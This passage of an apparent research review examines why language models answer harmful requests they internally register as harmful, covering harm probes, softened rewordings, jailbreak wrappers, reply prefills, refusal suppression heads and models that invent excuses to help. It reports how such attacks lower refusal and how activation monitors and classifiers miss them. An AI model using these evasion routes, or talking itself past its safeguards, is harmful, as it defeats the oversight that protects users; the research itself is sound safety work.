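| 0.1% | +3.44 | 41% | 8% |
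| 0.5% | +2.45 | 58% | 19% |
| 1% | +2.11 | 66% | 24% |
| 10% | +1.09 | 86% | 50% |

Lowering the threshold flags more requests of every kind, but it doesn't change their order, and the harmful requests that Gemma answers tend to lie closest to the harmless prompts. The gap is 33 percentage points at the strictest setting and 36 at the loosest. At the loosest setting, a service that received a million harmless requests a day would flag 100,000 of them and still miss half of the indirect requests that Gemma answers. Developers would face the same problem if they made the model itself refuse at a lower harm reading, since it would presumably begin to refuse many harmless requests as well.

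Other ways of reading the activations did no better. Karne trained two probes on 3,000 labelled prompts. One is a linear probe on the request's last token, and the other, an attention probe, learns which tokens of the whole prompt to weight most heavily. The comparison also included a version of Latent Guard. With each detector set to flag 1% of harmless prompts, these were the shares that it caught:

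| Detector | Indirect: refused / answered | Direct: refused / answered | Blunt: refused / answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 67% / 21% | 84% / 35% | 95% / 58% |
| Attention probe | 71% / 22% | 97% / 68% | 99% / 75% |
| Latent Guard | 66% / 24% | 78% / 28% | 88% / 17% |

All three detectors have respectable AUROCs on indirect requests, between 0.83 and 0.92, but most of the requests they catch are ones Gemma would have refused anyway. Of the 344 requests that Gemma answered only when they were worded more softly, each detector missed between 259 and 270. Even at a threshold that gives false alarms on 10% of harmless prompts, the attention probe missed 93 and Latent Guard missed 170.

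Classifiers that read only the text had the same weakness to varying degrees. Llama Guard 3 missed 321 of the 344, while gpt-oss-safeguard, a much larger model from OpenAI that reasons over a written policy, missed 153. Access to Gemma's activations therefore gave no advantage over the best text classifier, which weakens the idea that a detector inside the model can catch what refusal misses. Karne also paired the detectors, flagging a request if either one did, but no pair beat the best single detector within the same 1% limit on false alarms. In 15 of the 21 pairs, the two detectors missed the same requests more often than they would have if their errors were unrelated.

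### Is an indirect request simply a milder one?

A sceptic could say that the indirect request may really be less harmful, in which case Gemma's lower reading is accurate and its answer appropriate.

Karne replies by grading each answer against the original request instead of the softened one. Two automated graders both judged at least one answer harmful for 297 of the 344 requests (86%). Two human annotators saw the original request and did not know that Gemma might have received another version. One judged all 198 answers harmful, and the other judged 194 of 200 harmful. The indirect wording may have changed the harm reading, but it rarely made the answers useless to someone who wanted what the original request asked for.

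That settles what the answers contain, but how harmful a request is also depends on who is likely to be sending it. The rewriting instructions allowed a fictional frame or an innocent-sounding pretext in the indirect version, and called for a stated victim, illegality or malicious aim in the blunt one. A novelist might ask about the character and the elderly neighbour, but is unlikely to ask for a plan to rob an old woman. A lower harm reading could therefore be a fair estimate of the sender's purpose. Because the three versions differ in apparent purpose as well as directness, the experiment can't show how much of the drop comes from each. The practical concern remains either way, since a thief could send the same question as the novelist.

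Severity could also explain part of the gap between answered and refused requests in the same wording, if Gemma answers the milder topics and the detectors flag the graver ones. Karne split the indirect requests into eight categories of harm and found that in every category the text classifiers, taken together, caught a larger share of the refused requests than of the answered ones. But the categories are broad, and one like "violence and weapons" can include both mild and grave requests.

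### Lower harm readings in jailbreaks

The idea that weaker harm readings explain compliance predates this experiment. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Rimsky (2024) examined whether harm readings were weaker in jailbreaks that had worked on four open chat models. They computed a harm direction from pairs of requests, each containing a harmful request and a harmless version that ChatGPT had written by changing a few words. At the end of the instruction, activations on the jailbroken prompts were less similar to this direction than activations on the same requests without a jailbreak. The drop was clear in most of the models but slight in MPT-7B.

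But the size of the drop didn't correspond to how often the jailbreak succeeded. The "distractors" and "poems" jailbreaks lowered the harm similarity most, yet "poems" produced harmful answers to only about a third of requests in Vicuna 13B. In Qwen 14B, a role-play prompt called "evil confidant" lowered the similarity comparatively little and succeeded more than 96% of the time.

A threshold would explain some of this. Once the harm signal is low enough for the model to answer, lowering it further makes no difference. A prompt can also get past refusal but produce a reply too harmless to count as a success, which may be what happens with "poems". The "evil confidant" result fits the separate-signals view better, because the harm signal stayed fairly strong and the model still complied almost every time.

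In *JailbreakLens*, He, Xu and colleagues (2024) found a similar split between attack methods. They trained probes on harmful requests and harmless rewrites of them, then applied the probes to successful jailbreaks in five Llama and Vicuna models. In Llama-2-7B, the probes classified prompts from three methods as safe in every layer. These methods recast the request as a code-completion exercise, a form-filling task or a nested fiction. The probes classified prompts from AutoDAN and PAIR, which refine an attack over many attempts, as safe in the early layers but harmful in the last ones.

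The "safe" readings call for caution for two reasons. The probes approached 99% accuracy only from around the tenth layer, so their readings at earlier layers are less reliable. Also, when He and colleagues mapped the probes' directions to words, two of the three kinds of probe had "Sure" at one end and "cannot" or "Sorry" at the other. They take this to confirm that the directions represent safety. It could equally mean that the probes partly detect the model's inclination to refuse, in which case a successful jailbreak would register as safe almost by definition.

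The strongest support from jailbreaks comes from a more recent paper, *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026), in which Luo, Deng and colleagues tested whether a harm score predicts which attacks will succeed. They took 100 harmful requests, wrapped each in one of five kinds of jailbreak, and generated replies with Llama-3.1-8B. They based their main score on attention instead of a direction in the residual stream. To compute it, they inserted three learned vectors near the start of the prompt, measured how strongly the last token attended to them, and trained a classifier on these measurements to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones.

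The wrappers raised the share of harmful replies from 5% to 27%. Among the wrapped requests, a successful attack scored higher than a failed one only 22% of the time, where an uninformative score would give 50%. With the threshold set for about 5% false alarms, the score would have blocked 42.5% of the failed attacks and 14.8% of the successful ones, an imbalance much like the one in Karne's results. The same reversal appeared in scores that needed no inserted vectors and in requests without wrappers, although Llama answered only five of the unwrapped requests.

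Luo and colleagues also help explain why the size of the drop was such a poor guide in 2024. When they ranked the attacks by how much the wrapper changed the score, the ranking was close to chance. The score after wrapping was far more informative, as expected if the outcome depends on which side of a threshold the request ends up on.

The pattern does not hold everywhere. On Mistral, which already complied with 68% of the plain requests, the score was a poor predictor of which attacks would work. Among the seven stronger attacks tested on Llama, the reversal was clear for some, including AutoDAN, and nearly absent for others, including PAIR. The main result is also based on 27 successes, all of which an automated judge labelled.

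### Does the weaker signal cause the compliance?

When a harm reading falls as compliance rises, the drop may cause the compliance or merely accompany it, and Luo and colleagues leave this open. A second classifier, trained on the same internal measurements but to predict whether an attack succeeds, ranked successful attacks above failed ones 93% of the time. The activations therefore contain information about the coming reply that the harm score doesn't capture. A wrapper might weaken the harm signal and separately alter whatever governs compliance.

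Steering gives more direct evidence. In the published version of the 2024 paper, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) computed a "jailbreak vector" for each type of jailbreak. This vector is the average change that type of jailbreak makes to the activation at the request's last token. They subtracted one type's vector while the model processed successful jailbreaks of all types. In Vicuna 13B, this cut the success rate from 100% to an average of 2%, while subtracting random vectors of the same size left it at 66%.

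They repeated the test after removing the harm direction from every jailbreak vector. The success rate in Vicuna 13B fell only to 48%, with wide variation between types. In Qwen 14B it fell to 30%, compared with almost zero for the full vectors. Restoring the harm component therefore accounts for much of the return to refusal in these models, which supports the weak-signal view. But the stripped vectors still worked better than random ones, and in MPT-7B removing the harm direction made little difference. Ball and colleagues conclude that harm suppression is central to most of these jailbreaks but not the only mechanism. Their harm direction may also contain some refusal, since the models mostly refused the harmful half of each pair.

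Karne ran a steering test on Qwen3Guard, one of the text classifiers, but not on Gemma. Karne computed an explicitness direction by averaging the difference in activations between the blunt and indirect versions of the same requests. Without steering, Qwen3Guard flagged 26% of the indirect requests that Gemma had answered. Adding one full step along this direction to Qwen3Guard's activations, with the text unchanged, raised that share to 100%. Random directions had almost no effect.

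In one control, with the harm component removed, a full step still raised the share to 85%, although the harm reading barely changed. In another, a direction computed only from harmless prompts, again in blunt and indirect wordings, raised it to 96%. So bluntness itself affects the classifier's verdict, and much of that effect does not go through the harm direction. If the same is true of Gemma, a drop in its harm reading may partly be a drop in measured bluntness, and the model's assessment of the harm may have changed less than the reading did. Karne treats the result as consistent with the explanation but does not call it proof.

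Karne measured the harm and refusal readings under changes of wording only in Gemma. The replication on Qwen3-32B covered the model's replies and the text classifiers, but not its activations. Every request was a single message in English, so the evidence doesn't cover harmful aims that emerge over several turns. There was no system prompt, and Gemma's reasoning mode was off. Claude Opus 5 declined to rewrite 29 requests, mostly biological ones, which removed some of the most serious cases from the set.

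A weak harm signal can't explain every failure. Kwon found that when an attacker supplies the opening words of the reply, Qwen2.5-1.5B's refusal rate on harmful requests falls from 100% to 3%, even though the harm signal measured on the prompt doesn't change.

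## Third view: refusal is overridden after the request has been read

On the third view, by the time the model has read a request, it represents the harm strongly enough to refuse, and would refuse if nothing interfered. Refusal then fails while the model is writing, either in the opening words of the reply or, in models that reason before they answer, during the reasoning. Making the harm representation stronger or less sensitive to wording would therefore do little to prevent these failures.

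### Supplying the opening of a reply

Kwon gave small open chat models harmful requests and began each reply with a few words of agreement, called a prefill. This is a clean test because the prefill leaves the prompt unchanged. Information in a transformer moves only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the activation at the prompt's last token, where Kwon probes for harm, is exactly the same with or without the prefill.

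The unchanged reading therefore follows from the architecture, and Kwon doesn't present it as a discovery. What needed measuring was how high the reading is on the requests that the model goes on to answer. The harmful requests that Qwen2.5-1.5B answered after a prefill averaged 0.975 on the probe's scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.966 for harmful requests that it refused without a prefill and 0.055 for harmless ones. Four other models showed much the same pattern:

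| Model | Refusals without prefill | Refusals with prefill | Harm score of answered requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100% | 3% | 0.975 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 98% | 5% | 0.981 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 63% | 0% | 0.958 |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 100% | 0% | 0.907 |
| Phi-3-medium (14B) | 100% | 15% | 0.96 |

Qwen2.5-7B was slightly more resistant and still refused 24% of the time. Most replies that contained no refusal did comply with the request. Kwon examined 48 such replies from Qwen2.5-1.5B and found coherent harmful content in 45.

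The probe was trained on harmful requests that the model refuses and harmless ones that it mostly answers, so it could partly measure an inclination to refuse. That would be consistent with the third view, since the model would already have been on course to refuse when someone else's words replaced its own. But "harm" seems the better label for what the probe measures, because the model refused 59% of harmless requests that sound dangerous, yet these averaged only 0.23 on the probe. A more serious limit is that the high scores come from one style of request. The probe averaged only 0.49 on unsafe requests from a collection with different phrasing.

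### Putting the harm signal into the reply

If refusal fails because recognised harm has no effect on the reply, then adding the harm signal at the reply should restore refusals. Kwon first replaced the model's whole activation at the start of the reply with the average activation from harmful prompts. Refusals returned to 100%, but they also did so when the replacement came from harmless prompts, so the operation had disrupted the model's continuation, and the model then defaulted to refusing.

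Adding only the harm direction had a smaller but more believable effect. The model refused 48% of harmful requests, compared with an average of 14% for random directions of the same size, though these varied a lot and at least one reached 60%. In a repeat with 100 requests not used to compute the direction, the figures were 42% and 13%. The model refused only 12% of harmless requests. When Kwon added the direction to the prompt as well, refusals of harmful requests rose to 58%, but the model also refused 40% of harmless ones because it now represented their prompts as harmful too.

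The harm signal can still cause refusal after an agreeable opening, at least some of the time, but it has to be present early. Kwon added the harm direction to different parts of a window made up of the prefill (the opening words supplied by the attacker) and the next 18 tokens. Adding it to the whole window restored refusals to 41%. Adding it to only the first half, which covered the prefill and about seven of the model's own tokens, restored them to 42%. The second half alone restored them to 6%, even at double strength, and the first position alone to 9%. When Kwon added the direction only to tokens the model had generated, refusals stayed at 3% or below, so the signal apparently has to be there while the model processes the attacker's words.

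Transplanting a fuller state worked better. Kwon averaged the activations early in normal refusals, subtracted the average over the same stretch of prefilled replies, and added the difference to new prefilled replies. On 100 held-out requests, this raised refusals from almost none to 74%, while a random vector of the same size restored none. On Phi-3-mini, the refusal rate was 69% with the difference vector and 2% with a random one. Refusals of harmless requests rose by only six percentage points.

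Transplanting the state gave the strongest result of the set, but it shows only that a refusal can take over again after the model has seemingly agreed. The transplanted state comes from replies in which the model is already writing a refusal, so it carries the refusal itself as well as whatever triggered it. Whether recognised harm could start a refusal at that point has to be tested with the harm direction, which restored fewer than half of the refusals.

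### Ordinary text continuation

Kwon's next experiment makes it unlikely that something in the network shuts refusal down, which is what "overridden" suggests. When Kwon blocked the model's attention to the prefill while it generated its first few tokens, refusals rose from 3% to 24%, and the share of replies with harmful procedures fell from 51% to 18%. In a control that blocked the same amount of attention to other parts of the prompt, the figures were 1% and 50%.

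The base model has had no chat or safety training, so it has no refusals to suppress. Blocking its attention to the prefill cut harmful content from 64% to 25%, while the control left it at 64%. In the 7B base model, harmful content fell from 68% to 30%, with the control at 66%. Since the prefill has the same effect on a model that never learned to refuse, most of that effect must come from the general tendency of language models to continue a text the way it began.

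Safety training does contribute to the effect. With the prefill blocked, the chat model moved about eight times as much of the freed probability onto refusal words as the base model did. Kwon can't tell whether this is a suppressed refusal returning or just the chat model's default when its context is disrupted. Either way, it is a small part of the effect. On this evidence, the model complies because it is continuing an answer that has already been started, not because it weighs the harm and then sets it aside.

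### A weaker opening, and what it concedes

With a strong prefill, nearly every request gets an answer, so there is no way to check whether refusal fails first on requests with weaker harm readings. Kwon therefore tried an opening that acknowledges the request without agreeing to it. This produced 41 refusals and 29 answers.

The harm reading on the prompt now predicted whether the model would refuse, though not very well. Its AUROC was 0.63 at a middle layer and 0.72 at the best layer, but the second figure is optimistic because Kwon picked the layer after seeing the results. The length of the request and the number of alarming words predicted almost nothing (0.50 to 0.54), so the probe was picking up more than those two features. With only 70 requests, differences in topic or severity could still explain some of the probe's predictive power.

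This lends a fair amount of support to the view that the signal is too weak. The model tended to comply with the requests that had lower harm readings, much as Karne found with softer wordings, so the reading still matters once the reply has begun. The two views are compatible if refusal depends on how strong the harm signal is relative to the pressure to continue the text so far. With no prefill, that pressure would be low and only requests weakly represented as harmful would get through, while a strong prefill would override even a full-strength harm signal. Consistent with this, the harm direction restored refusals 86% of the time after the least committal opening that Kwon tried, and between 6% and 12% of the time after the most committal one.

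But the outcome depends on more than how strongly the model represents a request as harmful. A probe trained directly to distinguish refused requests from answered ones reached about 0.85 on the same 70 requests, compared with 0.64 for the harm direction. By the start of the reply, the activations contain a good deal of information about whether the model will refuse, beyond what the harm direction measures.

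### Failures with no supplied opening

Most people who get a harmful answer haven't written the start of it themselves, so the third view also needs evidence from ordinary requests. Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026) provide a little in *What the model knows but does not say*. They tested Gemma-3-27B on 20 unsafe medical requests, such as one to fabricate trial data, and 20 harmless ones. A second model, trained for the task, described Gemma's activations at each token in plain language, and an AI judge labelled each description as neutral, concerned about safety, or refusing.

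Gemma refused 14 of the unsafe requests and complied with six. While Gemma was reading, safety concern appeared in the descriptions for 11 of the 14 requests it refused and all six it answered, but for none of the harmless requests. Refusal appeared during reading for only five of the 14 refused requests, then for all 14 once Gemma began to write. It never appeared for the six answered requests.

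The third view predicts this sequence, with concern first and refusal forming later or not at all. But the difference between five out of 14 and none out of six could easily be real, and a sample this small can't rule out that refusal had started to form during reading. Hauke and colleagues also warn that the describing model may add knowledge of its own. The six failures fit the separate-signals view just as well, because the experiment doesn't show that a refusal was under way and then lost.

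### The refusal cliff in reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, which leaves much more time for refusal to fail. In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) tracked refusal through the chain of thought with a logistic-regression probe on the last layer's activations. Their refusal score is the probe's output at each token, which estimates the probability that the model will refuse. They trained the probe only at the final token of the fixed text that closes the reasoning, then applied it to every token from the start of the request onwards.

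In poorly aligned models, the score rose during the reasoning and levelled off at about the same level as in related, well-aligned models. It then dropped sharply over the last few tokens, which are part of the closing text. Yin and colleagues call this drop the refusal cliff. They examined it most closely in two small models, built on Qwen 7B and Llama 8B and trained to reason by imitating the much larger DeepSeek-R1. Phi and Qwen3-Thinking, which do well on safety benchmarks, showed little or no drop, and the score in such models sometimes rose at the end. Cutting the reasoning short made the drop smaller and refusals more common.

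To find the cause, they took each attention head's output at the cliff, on its own, and passed it through the probe:

$$s_{i,h} = W^\top \Delta h_{i,h} + b$$

Here $W$ and $b$ are the probe's weights and offset, and $\Delta h_{i,h}$ is what head $h$ in layer $i$ adds to the residual stream. A few heads, mostly in the deeper layers, strongly lowered the score. Yin and colleagues named them refusal suppression heads. Before any intervention, the two imitation-trained models gave harmful answers to about 32% of direct requests, and to 19% and 38% of disguised ones. Silencing 3% of the heads brought the rate of harmful answers below 10%.

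The behavioural result is stronger evidence than the head scores because it doesn't depend on the probe that selected the heads. It is still limited, because heads have several functions at once and Yin and colleagues silenced only a few in this test, since silencing many can make a model's output collapse. They also fine-tuned the models on only the 700 examples with the largest drops, which reduced harmful answers to between 3% and 6%. The success of so little training fits the idea that these models already recognised the harm.

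It is less certain what the score measures. The probe was trained on harmful requests that the model refused and harmless requests that it answered, so harmfulness and refusal overlap in its training data, as they do for the refusal direction. A high score in the middle of the reasoning might mean that the model is going to refuse, or only that the text is about something harmful. The probe was also trained only on the closing text, so its scores are most reliable there, and the long plateau before it is an extrapolation. The evidence for the drop is therefore stronger than the evidence that the model intended to refuse beforehand.

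### Where the reasoning settles the outcome

A more direct way to find where a model decides whether to refuse is to hold part of its reasoning fixed and see how much the answer still varies. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, did this with four open reasoning models and 2,446 requests, some clearly harmful and some borderline. For each request, they generated five chains of thought, then five answers from each chain. An automated judge scored every answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance).

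Let $s_i$ be all the scores for request $i$, and $s_{ij}$ the scores for the answers that follow its $j$-th chain of thought. If the model had made up its mind before it began to reason, the typical spread within one chain, $\mathbb{E}[\sigma[s_{ij}]]$, should be close to the spread over the whole request, $\mathbb{E}[\sigma[s_i]]$. It was smaller in every model:

| Model | Spread given the request | Spread given the reasoning as well |
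|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Some of this reduction is arithmetic, because five scores tend to spread less than 25 do, even if the reasoning makes no difference. But arithmetic can't explain cases like the request about identity theft for which three of the five chains always led to refusal and the other two always led to full compliance. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, gave almost perfectly predictable answers once its reasoning was fixed.

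Yamaguchi and colleagues then took 32 requests per model on which the reasoning clearly changed the outcome. They cut each chain of reasoning after each successive sentence and had the model finish it ten times from each cut. In the Llama model, the first sentence often determined the outcome, and openings with nearly the same meaning led to opposite results. For the identity theft request, an opening that described somebody else asking for help scored 0.00 over 15 attempts, while one that took up the question as the model's own scored 0.98. The same sentences had broadly the same effect on the Qwen model, which had learned from the same teacher. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome took shape more gradually. Its safety training taught it to reason about policies, but it is also more than twice as large, so the cause of the difference is unknown. The study didn't include leading proprietary models,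 so neither result is strong evidence about them.

These results seem to conflict with the refusal cliff. Both papers studied the Llama model. If its first sentence often determines whether it will comply, then a refusal score that stays high until the closing tokens can't be measuring a continuing intention to refuse. The plateau probably reflects recognition of harm, and the cliff is probably where a much earlier choice shows up in the activations. The conflict may be milder than it looks, because the papers used different requests and the 32 were picked for being changeable. On this reading, the third view's main claim that harm stays represented while refusal is lost still holds, but the loss happens earlier than the cliff suggests.

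The written reasoning also seems to influence by itself whether the model complies. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) steered the same Llama model towards compliance on requests that it normally refuses. Steering turned 39% of refusals into compliance when the model's original reasoning was kept, 70% when the reasoning was removed, and 94% when the model wrote new reasoning under steering. When they switched the steering off but kept the new reasoning, 48% of the effect remained. The new reasoning influenced the answer much as a prefill does, except that the model wrote it.

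### Reasoning that states the harm and goes on

Chains of thought sometimes show this failure explicitly. In one trace, a model writes that a request is dangerous or illegal, then starts to help in the next sentence. Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) catalogue such steps in *HarmThoughts*. They collected 1,018 traces from four open reasoning models, all of which an earlier project had marked as harmful or partly harmful, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 label each of the 56,931 sentences. People had first labelled a small sample, with good agreement.

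Two of the 16 labels directly describe this pattern. "Refusal suppression" marks sentences that acknowledge the need to refuse but override it, and "performative safety" marks warnings attached to harmful content that the model provides anyway. The first label covers 296 sentences and the second covers 678, together less than 2% of the total. Sentences that only noted a risk were more common, at 2,919.

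Kakkar and colleagues also looked at the five sentences before each trace first turned to harmful content. In 70% of the traces that did so, those sentences contained no safety concern and no attempt to justify helping, so most showed no open conflict between caution and compliance at that point. The models may still have recognised the harm, since a model can represent something without writing it down, and a warning could have come earlier in the trace. The catalogue contains no traces that ended safely, so we can't use it to estimate how often a stated concern leads to refusal.

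A model's written reasoning can look safer than its answer. *Chain of Risk* (2026) describes cases in which a fictional frame keeps the reasoning fairly innocuous, but the final response turns it into usable harmful instructions. In an example from *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026), the model plans in its reasoning to avoid harmful content, then produces it labeled as a simulation. A safety classifier passed the reasoning and flagged the answer. These cases show the model failing very late, but they are hand-picked and don't show whether the harm signal was still strong when the answer began.

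*Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) measured the harm signal as models reasoned toward an answer. After extra training on harmless maths, science or code, the models went from giving harmful answers to under 5% of harmful requests to giving them to between 60% and 95%. In many of these cases, the model reasoned its way to helping by inventing an innocent explanation, for instance that someone asking how to steal credit card data must be testing a shop's security. In more than 85% of these reasoning traces, the model also stated that the request was harmful or illegal. When asked directly, the models labelled 95% to 99% of the requests unsafe.

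This is close to an ideal case for the third view, but Yong and Bach also projected the activations of one of these models, s1.1-7B, onto a direction for perceived harm before and after each excusing sentence. The reading fell by 2.9 on average, and a second reading, for compliance, rose by 3.1. When they had the model rewrite the sentence without the excuse, neither reading moved much. Adding the perceived-harm direction back just after the excuse made the model refuse again, more often at higher strengths.

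Readings taken while a model writes, including Chua and colleagues' measurements of harm directions during the reply, need some caution because they partly reflect whatever words are at that position. A sentence about a well-meaning security tester is bound to sound less harmful than the request did. Kwon found that a prefill lowered the harm reading at the start of the reply from 2.80 to 0.22, but an irrelevant opening about a fun fact lowered it further, to −0.82, so the drop alone doesn't show suppression. The steering result is harder to dismiss, though adding a harm direction can also make models refuse harmless requests.

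If the drop is real, it supports the weak-signal view even in cases that the third view is meant to explain. The harm reading on the request itself can't have changed, for the same reason that a prefill can't change it. The model's own excuses would have weakened the harm signal at later positions, where the model was working out its answer.

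## Fourth view: the probes read wording, not the model's judgement

The first three views disagree about why a model complies, but they all assume the harm reading measures how harmful the model represents a request to be. Sceptics think this reads too much into a probe's score, because a probe learns whatever separates its training examples, which might be alarming words, a style of phrasing or the model's own inclination to refuse. A high score on a request that the model answered would then not show that the model had recognised the harm. Researchers can also be wrong about whether the model answered, because they often decide this by searching replies for stock refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry".

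Mishra and colleagues made the fullest case for this view in October 2026. They tested 38 ways of reading the activations of 15 open chat models, including Latent Guard, trained probes and several refusal directions, with training sets of different sizes. Each method read the activations at either the request's last token or the template's last token.

### Judgement and plan

They describe a harm score for request $x$, taken from model $m$, as a mixture:

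$$s_m(x) = a_m J_m(x) + b_m P_m(x) + \varepsilon$$

Here $J_m$ is the model's judgement of the request, which combines features that bear on harm, such as the topic and the act requested. $P_m$ is its plan, or how inclined it is to refuse. The weights $a_m$ and $b_m$ set how much each contributes, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. Nobody can solve for the weights directly, because $J_m$ and $P_m$ depend on many of the same features of the request.

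A score that mostly reflects the model's plan to refuse or comply can still detect harm well, since a well-trained model plans to refuse most harmful requests. But it is a poor check on the model, because a persuasive argument that makes the model less inclined to refuse will also lower the score.

Mishra and colleagues also separate a judgement that a classifier could learn from the text alone from one that goes beyond the text. The three possibilities predict different results:

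| Test | Judgement from the text alone | Plan to refuse | Judgement beyond the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the score follow the model's own refusals where models disagree? | No | Yes | No |
| How does it compare with classifiers that see only the text? | Ties | No prediction | Wins |
| How does it compare with the model's refusals at the same false alarm rate? | Ties or loses | Can win | Wins |
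| What does training on more harm labels do? | Helps, up to the level of the text classifiers | Hurts | Helps |

The first test uses the statistic described under the first view, $\Pi_{AB} = \pi_{AB} + \pi_{BA} - 1$. Suppose models A and B disagree about 100 requests, and the harm score for both is a count of violent words. In 70% of comparisons, a request that A refused scores higher than one that A answered, so $\pi_{AB}$ is 0.7. B answered every request that A refused and refused every request that A answered, so B's refusals score higher than its answers in only 30% of comparisons, and $\pi_{BA}$ is 0.3. The statistic is 0.7 + 0.3 − 1 = 0. If each model instead had its own score that ranked its own refusals higher 70% of the time, the statistic would be 0.7 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.4.

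This test counts only requests on which the models disagree, so a score could also pass by tracking an inclination to refuse that all the models share. Each pair disagreed on at least 115 requests, so the models' plans were far from identical, but the test can't rule out a shared inclination.

A second check supports the earlier finding that Latent Guard's score at the request's last token is nearly independent of the model's decision (a $\Pi$ of 0.04). An increase of one standard deviation in the score multiplied the odds of refusal by 2.4, but by only 1.15 after Mishra and colleagues controlled for the harm label and for how many other models refused the request. The corresponding factor for a classifier that counted words and never saw the model's activations was between about 1.09 and 1.14.

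### Readings at the request's last token

A monitor's score must be independent of the model's decision, but it must also detect harm. On held-out requests from familiar sources, every activation reading had an AUROC of at least 0.998. The word-count classifier reached 0.96 to 0.98 on the same requests, so we learn little from this test about what the activations add.

Mishra and colleagues therefore assembled 2,248 requests whose wording is misleading about whether they are harmful. The harmful ones use slang, misspellings, a justifying argument or a jailbreak wrapper. Some of the harmless ones have the same kind of wrapper. Others are ordinary instructions that an AI model made sound violent or criminal by changing a word or two, such as a request for synonyms for "happy" that the user can "murder" in an essay. To compare each detector with the model's own refusals, they set the detector's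 threshold so that it flagged as many harmless requests as the model refused, typically about 4.5%.

| Detector | AUROC | Harmful requests caught |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own refusals | – | 32.1% |
| Latent Guard, original version, request's last token | 0.62 | 22.5% |
| Latent Guard, more training data, request's last token | 0.65 | 24.1% |
| Linear probe, request's last token | 0.81 | 31.5% |
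| Word-count classifier | 0.75 | 23.9% |
| Linear classifier on sentence embeddings | 0.79 | 32.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.81 | 39.5% |
| Latent Guard, original version, template's last token | 0.78 | 43.9% |

The original Latent Guard ranked harm less accurately than the word-count classifier in every model. That comparison is a little unfair because Latent Guard had 200 training examples and the word-count classifier had 4,000, but with the same 4,000 examples Latent Guard only improved to 0.65. The linear probe beat word counts in 14 of the 15 models and roughly tied with the sentence-embedding classifier. Neither Latent Guard nor the linear probe caught more harmful requests than the model already refused.

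A detector can appear to recognize harmful requests inside jailbreak wrappers when it is actually reacting to the wrappers. At its published threshold, Latent Guard flagged 89% of the wrapped harmful requests to Gemma-3-12B, but it also flagged 79% of the wrapped harmless ones. In Qwen3-32B it flagged only 3% of the wrapped harmless requests but missed 80% of the harmful ones. Its miss rate and false-positive rate added up to between 0.78 and 0.96 in every model, while random guessing would give 1. Llama Guard 3's sum was 0.50.

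Mishra and colleagues reproduced Zhao and colleagues' finding that harm readings survive jailbreaks when they set a probe's threshold using ordinary harmless requests. The probe flagged 72% of the persuasive requests and 79% of the jailbreak-wrapped ones that the models had answered. But it also flagged 35% of the reworded harmless requests, while the models refused 4.5% of those same requests. The probe still flagged harmful requests more often, so the effect isn't purely an artefact, but a study that tested only harmful jailbreaks would greatly overstate it.

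The prompt's text contains enough information to do better. Jev, a commercial classifier from the company TypeSafe that sees only the prompt, reached an AUROC of 0.90 and caught 66.8% of the harmful requests. TypeSafe hasn't published Jev's size or training data, so Jev may be a much more capable model than the ones being tested.

### Readings at the template's last token

Moving Latent Guard to the template's last token, with the same 200 training examples, raised the share of requests it caught from about 23% to 44%, compared with the 32% that the models refused. These are medians across models, and the typical gain over refusal within one model was smaller, at about 7 percentage points. The 44% is the best result in the table, but the score behind it closely follows the model's decision. On the reworded requests its $\Pi$ was 0.42, close to the 0.49 for the probability that the reply opens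 with a refusal.

Two further results suggest that the score reflects the plan. Four readings designed as refusal directions caught about as much as the score did, between 40% and 45%. Training on more harm labels also made the linear probe worse at this position. With 100 examples of each kind, it caught 8.2 percentage points more than the model's refusals did, but with 2,000 it caught 2.5 points less. If the probe were reading a judgement of harm, the extra labels should have improved it. They seem instead to have pulled it away from the contrast between refusing and answering, and its $\Pi$ fell from 0.25 to 0.12.

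The 38 readings fall into two groups. Those with $\Pi$ of 0.18 or less gained at most 3 points over the model's refusals, and none beat the refusals consistently across models. Those with $\Pi$ of 0.25 or more gained 4 to 10 points. Many readings share methods and training data, so they are not 38 separate tests, but none was both largely independent of the decision and clearly better than refusal.

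A graded score for the model's plan to refuse can catch more than the refusals themselves, because it also registers cases where the model came close to refusing. The score also repeats the model's mistakes. Asked for a three-step plan to "assassinate procrastination", Qwen3-8B declined before it offered any help, and Latent Guard flagged this harmless request at the last token of the template but not at the last token of the request. When a user presented a question about invoice fraud as fraud prevention, Gemma-3-12B began explaining how people fabricate invoices, and Latent Guard missed the request at both positions.

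### What counts as a refusal

All of the template reading's gain comes from harmful requests that the model supposedly answered. Mishra and colleagues labelled the replies by string matching, counting a reply as a refusal if it contained a phrase from a fixed list. They then had an external language model examine 135 replies to harmful requests that had been labelled as answers. Only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitised, or refused in words that weren't on the list.

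Such errors can create an apparent gap between recognition and refusal. In one case, a user asked Qwen3-8B for statistics to support an insulting stereotype about blondes, and it replied that there was no credible scientific evidence for the claim. String matching recorded this refusal as an answer. Because the template reading had correctly flagged the request, the case appeared in the data as harm that the model had detected but not refused.

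The 135 replies came from three models and were spread evenly over three kinds of rewording, so we can't apply the rate of 13 in 135 to other studies. Joad and colleagues found a milder error on XSTest, a benchmark of harmless requests that sound dangerous and harmful requests with similar wording. String matching agreed with human labels on 90.0% of replies, and WildGuard, a classifier trained to recognise refusals, agreed on 96.3%. The replies that the human annotators disagreed on offered partial help, and no method can label those correctly without a rule for what counts as complying.

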